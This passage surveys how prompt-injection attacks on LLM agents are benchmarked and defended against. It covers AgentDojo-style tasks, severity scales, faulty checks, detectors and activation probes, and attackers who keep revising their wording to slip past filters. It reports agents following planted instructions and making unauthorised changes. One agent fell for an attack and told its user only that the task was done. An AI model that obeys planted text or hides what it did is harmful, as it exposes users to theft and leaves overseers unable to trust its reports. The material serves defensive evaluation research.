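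The AgentDyn benchmark keeps AgentDojo's structure. It has 60 user tasks and 28 injection tasks across shopping, GitHub and daily life, which combine into 560 cases. Every user task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must read to finish. The tasks average 7.1 steps and 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications for AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, classes 42 of the 60 requests as leaving some action or parameter open. AgentDyn mainly improves the measurement of usefulness, and it relies on the same kind of evidence as AgentDojo to show that an attack succeeded.

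### Checks that a model writes and code runs

Writing environments and checks by hand limits how many domains a benchmark can cover. Mou and colleagues had language models do most of this work for ToolHazard-Bench, which has 28 environments, 512 tools and 87 tasks that average nearly 16 steps. A model wrote each environment as a working program, and other model-driven agents tested it. An attacking agent then looked for text fields that an outsider could change and that the target agent would read while doing its normal task.

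To score a run, GPT-4.1-mini breaks the user's task and the attacker's goal into conditions and writes a small function to test each one. The functions then run as ordinary code on the final state. The model could still write a bad check, but text planted in a run cannot change what the check returns. Three master's students reviewed the tasks and compared the functions' results with human judgement on one run per task. The results matched human judgement more than 95% of the time.

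The attack success rate on ToolHazard-Bench is the average share of conditions met. If the hotel booking and the stolen data were separate conditions, an agent that met only one would get half a point for the attack, compared with zero in AgentDojo. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the attacks fully succeeded.

Mou and colleagues tried six wordings of the attack for each task. The table gives each model's lowest and highest attack success rates among the six.

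| Model | Least effective wording | Most effective wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.7% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.7% | 43.2% |

One attack wording, which earlier benchmarks had used, was the least effective against all seven models. A test with only that wording would have made GPT-5 look almost immune. The choice of wording also changes which model looks safer. A second wording succeeded 30% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 63% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a third succeeded 76% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 33% against Gemini.

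AgentDojo's results had the same pattern. Three attack wordings succeeded less than 6% of the time against GPT-4o, and a fourth succeeded about half the time. Because an attacker could pick the best wording for each case, Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a case as a successful attack if any wording in a set works. This is still only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, since they can use wordings outside the set.

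ToolHazard-Bench's score for the user's task, unlike AgentDojo's utility under attack, does not depend on whether the agent also did anything harmful. Under one wording, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84% on the users' tasks while the attack scored 73%, so the model must have done at least part of both in many runs.

InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ToolHazard-Bench all plant the attack text where the agent is expected to read it. Their success rates therefore estimate how often an attack succeeds once the agent encounters it. A poisoned file on a real drive is less likely to do harm, because the agent may never open it.

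Other benchmarks look for evidence in the files that a run leaves behind. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attacked agents through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Each of its 155 cases has its own rule-based program that searches for a specific sign of the attack, such as leaked data in a finished document or a false record in the agent's memory. These checks can catch an agent that finishes the user's job but corrupts the product. Three experts reviewed every case and its checking program. Two language models also assessed whether each program looked for a sign that matched the attack, but they did not judge whether attacks succeeded.

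### What changes when the environment keeps its state

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a persistent state makes a difference. The benchmark puts agents through conversations that average 14.7 turns, with tools that change files, permissions and approvals. Of its 22 attack families, 13 involve a user who pressures or misleads the agent, and the other nine work only through content in the environment, in tool outputs or in the agent's memory.

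BLINDSPOT records the state before and after every step, because the same action can be allowed at one moment and forbidden at another. For example, an agent may share a confidential file with an outsider while a manager's approval is valid, but not after it expires. Checking only whether the file ended up shared would not distinguish the two cases.

The researchers compared this environment with a text-only control that kept the conversation and the policies, but in which nothing the agent did carried over to later turns. They counted a completion as unsafe if the agent, when attacked, did, enabled or caused something the policy prohibits. Letting the effects of the agent's actions carry over raised the rate of unsafe completions for all 13 models. The smallest rise was from 1% to 2%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the largest was from 44% to 58%, for Mistral Large 3. GPT-4o's rate rose from 15% to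 22%. A one-point rise for a single model could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13.

Asif and colleagues suggest that evaluating only responses can hide failures. However, the control changed both the agent's situation and the evidence available to the evaluator. When state persists, an early action can make a later harmful one possible, so some of the additional failures may be new rather than previously hidden.

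In the same paper, the researchers also isolated the effect of the evidence by labelling the same runs again with only part of the information and comparing the results with their final labels.

| Evidence used | Agreement with final labels | Unsafe completions missed | Unnecessary refusals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final response only | 71% | 22% | 18% |
| Model judge only | 86% | 11% | 9% |
| State and policy checks only | 89% | 7% | 14% |
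| Checks and model judge | 96% | 3% | 4% |

The final labels came from the same checks and judges, plus human review of difficult cases, so these figures make the last three rows look better than they are. The final response is still plausibly the weakest evidence, because an agent may claim to have shared a file when the call failed, or write a cautious reply after sharing it.

The model judge did better than the checks on unnecessary refusals, because whether a refusal was justified often depends on context. BLINDSPOT therefore uses judges only for questions the checks cannot settle, and requires them to cite evidence from the run. If the recorded state shows that a file was shared, a judge cannot overrule it. This limits how much a fooled judge could distort the results, though a judge could still misread the cases it receives.

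### Results for current models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives results for models from late 2026. PromptArmor, a security vendor, based the attacks on real ones its researchers had found. It added the attacks to professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

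| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is well within the margins of error. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that attacks succeed, and it promotes the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. The results are therefore not a reliable measure of how often ordinary attacks work. The large differences between models are more informative because every model faced the same benchmark, but ToolHazard-Bench suggests that other wordings could change how the models rank.

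In FrontierBreach, the newest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the hardest to attack. On the earlier BIPIA benchmark, by contrast, models that ranked higher for general ability were easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.64. Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, and suggested that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

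Both 2026 comparisons tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the lowest rate of unsafe completions in BLINDSPOT, at 2%, but attacks succeeded against it a third of the time in FrontierBreach. Both figures may be correct, because the benchmarks use different tasks and attacks, and most of BLINDSPOT's attack families involve a manipulative user.

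## When does a benchmark's harm check miss the harm?

A state check gives better evidence of harm than a detector's flag, but it can still miss damage that its author did not think of. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, regraded AgentDojo runs by the severity of the agent's worst action and found that one defence with a perfect score had let an attack through.

### A seven-level severity scale

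The scale runs from L0 to L6. An action's level depends on whether the environment offers a way to undo it, whether it reaches anyone besides the user, and whether it gives someone access they didn't have. A program assigns the levels from the record of tool calls, using a table of what each tool can do. It counts a change only if the call's arguments match the attacker's goal, such as by containing the attacker's address, so an email the user asked for does not count. The program does not use AgentDojo's own verdict.

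The study covered 410 runs in AgentDojo's workspace environment, with four models, five attacker goals and one attack wording. In 300 of the runs, Owiredu-Ashley compared undefended agents with agents that had spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model. The other 110 runs used only GPT-4o mini and tested a tool filter, which takes dangerous tools away from the agent. The table gives the number of GPT-4o mini runs at each level in the main comparison and in the filter test.

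| Level | Worst thing the agent did | No defence | Spotlighting | No defence (filter test) | Tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful | 15 | 19 | 28 | 54 |
| L1 | Tried a harmful action, but a control blocked it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | Made a reversible change affecting only the user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L3 | Made an irreversible change affecting only the user | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
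| L4 | Affected another party, an outside address or shared data | 30 | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| L5 | Gave somebody new access or powers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L6 | Completed a chain of harmful actions of rising severity | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | **AgentDojo's attack success rate** | 48% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

According to AgentDojo's check, the tool filter stopped every attack. But in one run, after the filter had removed its email tool, the agent created a calendar event titled "Important message!" and invited the attacker's address. The check tested only for an email to that address, so it recorded a successful defence. One run in 55 is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the check's count of zero successful attacks was wrong. The filter still did very well on the severity scale, reducing harmful runs from 27 to 1.

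Spotlighting lowered attack success from 48% to 40%, while the number of severe runs (L5 or L6) rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks Spotlighting failed to stop became more dangerous, but the counts are too small to support that. If four severe runs were split at random between two groups of 50, a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen about 62% of the time.

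The third disagreement is about averaging over models. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nothing harmful in their 200 runs, so every harmful action in the study came from GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model. Averaging either attack success rate or severity over all four models would hide this. AgentDojo's own attack success rate shows the same split when broken down by model.

The column totals show a larger gap. The scale found harm in 94 runs, but AgentDojo's check counted only 66 successful attacks, so it scored at least 28 harmful runs as failed attacks. A probable reason is that two of the five attacker goals had two parts, sending information out and then deleting something. If an agent did only the first part, the check would count the attack as failed.

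Owiredu-Ashley also had three recent models grade 188 of the runs, including all 94 harmful ones and 94 harmless ones. The models gave the same level as the program in 86% to 97% of cases, but all three graded every L6 run as L4. The scale itself may partly explain this. Its standard example of L6 is an agent that emails data to an outsider and then deletes the sent message. In the study's table of tools, the email is L4 and the deletion is L3, so the severity does not rise from the first step to the second.

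The levels also describe the kind of harm, not its size. An unwanted calendar invitation to a stranger is L4, while deleting the only copy of a user's thesis is L3. The program also needs the attacker's goal to have a recognisable target, so the study left out a goal whose recipients varied from run to run.

### Attacks that partly succeed

When a check requires the attacker's whole goal to be met, as AgentDojo's did with the Paris hotel booking, it counts partial successes as failures and the score understates harm. The same happens when the agent gets a detail wrong. If it sends the $900 specified in the poisoned bill but miscopies the attacker's account number, AgentDojo's check doesn't count the attack as a success.

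Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Render Before Reading*. Their defence turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions they see in images. They scored the same AgentDojo runs twice. The strict score counts an attack only if it produces the exact outcome the attacker wanted, while the relaxed score also counts attempts with wrong or incomplete arguments. The last column below is calculated from their rates.

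| Model | Strict: text → image | Relaxed: text → image | Share of successes the defence removes, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% → 7.7% | 32.3% → 12.3% | 74% / 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% → 41.5% | 86.2% → 47.7% | 50% / 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% → 49.2% | 95.4% → 55.4% | 45% / 42% |
| Grok 4.3 | 32.3% → 23.8% | 32.3% → 26.2% | 26% / 19% |

Across all ten models, the relaxed score was at most 6.2 points higher than the strict score. The difference is modest, but wherever the two scores differ, the strict one gives the defence more credit. One possible cause is that models misread long numbers in images. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly copied every word containing digits or address symbols from text, but only 92.7% of them from images. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this explains the whole difference.

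The relaxed score can also count harm that wouldn't happen. International account numbers contain check digits, so a real bank would reject most miscopied ones and the $900 would stay in the user's account. The same attempt might lose the user money in a system that doesn't check the digits.

Several researchers replace the yes-or-no verdict with categories. In *AgentArmor* (2025), a language model sorts runs by whether the attack failed, completed only some of the required actions, used the wrong parameters, or fully succeeded. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) distinguishes among refusals, partial delivery of malicious content, attacks that the agent's software intercepts, and attacks that get through. Unlike a single rate, these categories also show where an attack stopped.

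The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that four of five benchmarks rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no checks, and argues that such checks miss many attacks. It recommends judging the agent's whole sequence of reasoning and actions. That would catch more partial attacks, but if a language model does the judging, the planted text could fool it too.

### Attacks that only seem to succeed

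Some checks overstate harm. Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted, regardless of the arguments. Under that rule, an agent that reads the poisoned bill and correctly pays the supplier $100 counts as compromised, because the attacker also wanted a transfer. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs and required the arguments to match, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

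The benchmark had a second fault. Its software planted the attack text only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. The field did not match for 39 of the 43 attacks, so the text never reached the agent, but each run still counted as a test of that attack. Undelivered attacks usually make an agent look safer, but here the effect varied by model because the agents encountered whatever content was already in the shared environment. After both faults were fixed, the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 62.8% to 0%. The model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks and never followed it. Shaw does not conclude that the model is safe, because the attacks did not adapt to it.

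Shaw's repair is a test program that does not start if there is nowhere to put the planted text, or if the user's task will never lead the agent to it. The attacker's success condition must also specify arguments, such as the destination address.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the set the agent had chosen for each step, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When they let GPT-4o choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Most of the successful attacks had depended on the benchmark overriding the agent's choice of tools.

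They also found errors in AgentDojo's measure of useful work. In several tasks, the planted text replaced information the user needed, including the items and amounts on a bill. An agent that ignored the attack still could not pay the $100 due, because the bill no longer showed the amount. These failures make every defence appear to reduce useful work more than it does, and no defence can prevent them.

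Other utility checks were too rigid. One required a recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent failed if it sent the right message and another one. Repairing both kinds of error raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. The first repair is clearly right, but whether the second is right depends on what utility under attack should mean, since the extra message may be an unwanted side effect. If the utility check stops penalising the extra message, another check has to detect it.

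### Agents too weak or too hesitant to do harm

An agent that cannot operate its tools will also fail at the attacker's task. Its attack success rate is correct for that agent but understates the rate for a more capable one. *WASP*, a benchmark for web agents, calls this "security by incompetence". Its attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted.

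Shaw screened models with ten trivial tool tasks before testing their security. One small coding model failed all ten because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls. Shaw reports such a model's security as unmeasurable. An agent that passes the screen may still be too weak to carry out a complicated attack. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, therefore reports attempts at the attacker's goal separately from successes, as *WASP* does.

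Hesitation can lower the score in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default prompt, no attack succeeded. In the records, the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. They therefore told it, in an autonomy prompt, that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. With that prompt, their seven fixed attack wordings succeeded in 1.5% of cases. When human and automated attackers could revise their attacks, at least one attack worked in 97.6% of the banking cases without the image defence.

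The autonomy prompt alone therefore exposed only a little of the weakness, and adaptive attacks exposed the rest. Zhang and colleagues did not report adaptive attacks on the model with its default prompt, so it is unclear how many of those attacks the model's caution would have stopped.

It is also debatable whether a score should discount hesitation at all. An agent that asks before sending $900 to an unfamiliar account has protected its user, at least until the user replies. An operator who will deploy the agent with the default prompt needs the rate under that prompt. That rate becomes misleading if the operator later tells the agent to stop asking questions, or if nobody is there to answer. Testing with and without that instruction, and reporting how much of the users' work the agent completes in each case, would show which situation the score describes.

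### Tools that report changes they did not make

A state check also relies on the simulated tools working as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited tools in four agent benchmarks. For most of the tools, they turned the description the agent sees into a list of testable conditions, called the tool in a fresh environment, and checked the state before and after the call against those conditions.

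The clearest mismatch was in MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent tries to write to a record, the benchmark checks the format of the request and replies that it has "executed successfully", but no record changes. The developers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but the agent never sees the disclosure, and the benchmark's grader counts the reply as evidence that the write happened. Published success rates on these tasks (0% to 71%) therefore measure how often models sent a suitable request.

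MedAgentBench has no attacker, but the same design would distort an attack test. Suppose the simulated bank reports that the $900 was transferred but leaves the balance unchanged. A check based on the tool's reply would record a theft, while one based on the balance would record a failed attack.

AgentDojo grades from stored state, but it has faulty tools too. At least 5 of its 25 state-changing tools don't behave as described. One updates scheduled payments but cannot turn a recurring payment into a one-off, even though it reports success. If an attacker tried to stop a user's monthly rent payment this way, the state check would record a failed attack, though the same attack might have worked at a real bank. Another marks a calendar event as cancelled but leaves it in the listings, although its description says the event will disappear.

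Five is a minimum, because the checking program missed most of the faults that Bellibatlu and colleagues planted to test it. The number of affected scores may still be small. In the banking environment, they found that the verdicts on 3 of the 16 user tasks might depend on the faulty payment tool, and they included two of those only because their software could not work out what the check reads. They did not do the same analysis for attackers' goals.

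A benchmark tool can have a fault that doesn't change the results. In tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, one tool adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but the tool also accepts suspended lines and bills for them. Researchers altered 1,120 reference solutions so that each topped up a suspended line. The benchmark passed them all with the faulty tool and failed them all once the tool was repaired. However, none of the five original solutions they replayed for this tool used it on a suspended line.

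Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that graders check the stored state rather than the tool's reply, and that maintainers audit the tools as well as the tasks. In their view, a benchmark may simplify reality if the simplification is disclosed where the agent can read it. Correcting a tool's description can therefore work as well as correcting its code.

### Changes outside the attacker's goal

Most attack checks test for only one goal, so they miss any other damage the agent does. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark that checks for every change the user did not authorise. Its 201 office tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and none includes an attacker. Each task has a list of permitted changes. A program extracts every change the agent made and counts any that are not on the list as collateral damage, except trivial bookkeeping such as marking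 an answered email as read.

In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint. The complaint has an internal ticket, which the request does not mention. Four of the eleven models replied to the client and then commented on the ticket. A check that only tests for the reply would pass all four.

Over 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised change. Among runs that met the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, but this is inflated by 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding an email when two emails fit the description, where the agent should ask first. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change, which is the better estimate of how often a check for task success would miss one.

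Models with similar success rates made unauthorised changes at very different rates. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

These rates depend on which changes the benchmark counts as harm. If it counts only those visible to outsiders, the overall rate drops from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people also independently judged 106 possible changes without seeing the program's verdicts. A majority gave a clear yes or no on 78, and their verdict matched the program's on 72 of those. The other 28 had no clear majority, so for about a quarter of the changes it is uncertain what the user had authorised.

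An agent could get a perfect score on this measure by asking about everything, so SABENCH also measures needless questions on the unambiguous tasks. Agents asked them in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most needless questions and also made the fewest unauthorised changes.

A list of permitted changes would have caught the calendar invitation that got past the tool filter. The user had asked for lunch with Sarah, so an event with a stranger would not have been on the list, and nobody would have needed to predict that an attacker might use the calendar. However, somebody must write a list for every task and decide the doubtful cases. Evaluators must also test agents without an attacker, because SABENCH shows that agents make some unauthorised changes even then. Otherwise, a broad check would count the agents' ordinary mistakes as effects of the attack.

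Even a complete list of changes doesn't show whether the user found out about them. Shaw also recorded whether a compromised agent told its user. GPT-5.6 Terra fell for one of the 43 attacks when undefended and reported only that the requested task was done. This is a single case, but an agent's silence can make the damage worse, because a user who hears about a transfer at once may still be able to recall it.

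### The case for a simple score

A yes-or-no score has advantages. When fixed code decides whether the attacker's goal was met, anyone can rerun it on the same records and get the same answer, and researchers testing different defences can compare their results. The criterion is also set before the runs begin, so researchers have less room to choose a definition of harm that favours their own defence. A severity scale requires more judgement, and some of that judgement has to be redone for each environment. For example, overwriting a file is irreversible in AgentDojo's cloud drive, but not in one that keeps old versions.

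A finer measure may not change the conclusion. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, strict and relaxed scoring ranked the ten models in the same order, apart from one tie, and neither showed the defence making any model worse. Either score would have been enough to tell whether the defence helped.

Detecting changes in rare outcomes also takes many more runs. To detect a rise in severe outcomes from 2% to 6% with 80% power, a study needs about 370 runs in each group, and the spotlighting comparison had 50. Studies often have too little data even for the simple score. Shaw calculated that 43 attacks were too few to reliably detect a fall in attack success from 60% to 35%.

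These advantages depend on the check being correct and staying the same. Rerunning a faulty check repeats its error, as the 21.7% figure shows. Benchmarks also change. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* fixed bugs in AgentDojo's tasks, and the original project has adopted most of the fixes, so two AgentDojo scores may come from different versions of the test.

Researchers who save the full record of each run don't have to choose between a simple score and a detailed one. The benchmark Shaw audited kept only percentages, so readers could not have found its errors from the published results. Shaw's replacement stores every tool call with its arguments and result, any block, and the version of the test. With these records, researchers can recompute the original score, correct a faulty check or apply a severity scale without running the agents again.

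## Do good detector scores carry over to a working agent?

Operators choosing a detector usually have a published score, measured on a fixed collection of attacks and harmless texts. They rarely know how many of the attacks that would work on their own agent the detector will flag. The agent may read a different kind of text, the detector may have learned quirks of the collection, and attackers can change their wording. Any one of these can make a detector with a near-perfect published score perform poorly on the agent.

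### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

A detector inside an agent reads tool outputs such as transaction records, calendar entries and short confirmations, but developers more often test detectors on prompts and documents. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen released detectors on tool outputs.

Testing a detector requires some outputs known to be harmless and others known to contain an attack. Liu ran the tool calls that AgentDojo lists for its user tasks, without a language model and in an environment with no planted text, so all 339 outputs were harmless. Liu then planted one of AgentDojo's attack texts in every field an attacker could write to and repeated the calls. Any output that differed from its clean version contained attack text. Searching for the attack's wording would have missed some cases because AgentDojo moves the line breaks when it formats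 long text.

Liu repeated this with 1,533 harmless outputs from tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Tau-bench has no attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third test set was BIPIA.

Liu adjusted each detector's threshold on each set until the detector flagged 1% of the harmless items, then measured the share of attacks it caught. This slightly overstates the detectors' performance, since an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic. The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The two false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold instead, and a task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs.

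| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | tau-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
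| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. This matters because a 2025 comparison of open detectors relied on BIPIA to conclude that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. Across all fifteen, a detector's rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.01. Between the two agent benchmarks it was 0.28, which could easily be due to chance with so few detectors.

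False alarms were more consistent. A detector that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on tau-bench too, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67. False-alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor predictor of the rates on either benchmark. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 67% of tau-bench's. PIGuard gave its maximum score to an output that only confirmed a password update. Operators can easily check for this problem by running the detector on a sample of their own agent's outputs, without needing any attacks.

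Two detectors did well on both agent benchmarks. Horizon-Labs caught 82% of the attacks on AgentDojo and all 584 on tau-bench, and Wolf Defender caught 74% on AgentDojo and 91% on tau-bench. The AgentDojo figures come from three attack wordings, but Horizon-Labs caught 88% with five others. A small classifier can therefore recognise many of the instructions that benchmarks plant in tool outputs.

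The Horizon-Labs detector caught only 38% of the attacks in BIPIA, though some of those it missed may matter little. BIPIA includes attacks that only ask for an unrelated, harmless task, and every detector except PIGuard caught at most 39% of those. Liu ran no agents, so the study shows how many attacks each detector caught but not how much harm those attacks would have done.

### What the training data explains

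Liu could examine the training data of two detectors. PIGuard's includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. BIPIA splits its attacks into training and test halves, and 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half appear word for word in PIGuard's data. None of the test attacks do, and PIGuard's 95.1% score comes only from the test half, so PIGuard did not simply memorise the answers. But both halves come from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of emails and tables, so the score measures how PIGuard performs on material very similar to its training data.

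PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 inside tau-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 56% of those containing a new one. The comparison is rough because only nine instructions were new, but training on an instruction did not visibly help PIGuard detect it in different surrounding text.

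Horizon-Labs's training data includes five public datasets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks in those datasets, though a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases.

Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. That fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, but not every detector in the table. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only a fifth of the AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet it caught more than half the attacks on both agent benchmarks. Part of the explanation may be that AgentDojo's attacks are blunt commands addressed to the model, much like those a user types into a chatbot. Liu gives this explanation for Prismor, which did well on AgentDojo and badly on tau-bench. Knowing a detector's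 training data helps to spot an inflated score, but is less reliable for predicting how the detector will do on a new agent.

### Probes that learn the shape of a conversation

A detector can also score well on an agent's own data by picking up on something other than the attack. Kale and Vishwanath studied probes that read an agent's activations just before it acts. The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read planted text with other moments from the same attacked runs, which count as harmless. In AgentDojo, for example, planted text tends to arrive at predictable points and makes the tool output longer, so the two groups differ in more than the attack.

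To test how well position and length alone predict an injection, the researchers trained a simple classifier on seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the number of messages so far, and three are text lengths. The classifier uses neither the text of the conversation nor the model's activations. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for real probes. A near-perfect score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe recognises injections.

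They then built harmless cases to match each attack. The "clean twin" of the poisoned bill is the same point in the same task, but with an untouched bill. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting but replaces the request with a harmless notice, such as a change of meeting time. A third kind contains an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

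The researchers compared a standard probe with one whose training data also included clean twins and look-alikes. The second probe also used a different type of classifier, so they tested that classifier on the standard data to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives medians over six open models.

| | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched data |
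|---|---|---|---|
| **Applications seen in training** | | | |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Successful attacks flagged | 79% | 91% | 95% |
| **New applications** | | | |
| Clean twins flagged | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Successful attacks flagged | 80% | 69% | 82% |

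Matched training data greatly reduced the false alarms. In familiar applications, the share of successful attacks flagged also rose from 79% to 95%, but 12 of those 16 percentage points came from the new classifier. In new applications, the improved probe did little better overall than the standard probe. It was clearly better for two of the six models and clearly worse for two.

The rows also use different thresholds. The false-alarm rows use the default, at which the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to a slower second check, and the improved probe 74,000. The rows for successful attacks use a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal outputs in the training applications. At that setting, each probe would send about 20,000 outputs per million in familiar applications. The standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes, down from 98% at the default, so a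 strict threshold already avoids much of the false-alarm problem.

Thresholds don't always carry over, however. The researchers also trained a plain text classifier on the matched data. In new applications, it ranked attacks above their clean twins almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But with the threshold from the training applications, it flagged only 38% of the successful attacks in the new ones. Setting the threshold on each new application's own harmless traffic raised this to 87%. The same change raised the standard probe's share to 87% but lowered the improved probe's to 74%.

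Harmless training examples may also fix false alarms only on text that resembles them. Kale and Vishwanath used only one attack format for their look-alikes. When they put the same kind of harmless notice into two other formats, the improved probe flagged 49% of these notices in familiar applications, compared with 11% in the format it trained on.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found the same limit in classifiers that screen prompts. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security topics from public sources. Training on harmless examples written to resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. None of the three detectors they trained had a threshold that gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less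 on the public prompts. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so ordinary traffic would cause fewer false alarms. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Hashmi and colleagues' improvement on NotInject, which also came from adding similar examples to the training data.

### Attackers who revise their attacks

The attacks described so far were fixed texts, but *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against an attacker who keeps revising the text. The attacker can write to one place the agent will read, such as a hotel review, and can see how many times the attack succeeded. They don't know which defence is running, what the user asked for, or what score a detector gave. A language model proposes new wordings based on earlier results, with six rounds per target. Each wording has to work across several user requests, because a real attacker who posts a review doesn't know who will read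 it.

PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack to 0% on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. After six rounds of revision, attacks succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. The rate rose from 7% to 15% for a ProtectAI detector, and from 13% to 33% for DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injected text. Revised attacks succeeded 52% of the time against the same agent with no defence, so PIGuard still prevented roughly half of them, but it also stopped a lot of ordinary work.

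With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent, revised attacks against PIGuard succeeded only 4.6% of the time. The filter was the same, so the difference must come from the agent and how well the search did against it. To succeed, an attack has to get past the filter and persuade the agent, and wording that did both was evidently harder to find for Gemini. A score measured on the detector alone could not have shown this difference because it only covers getting past the filter.

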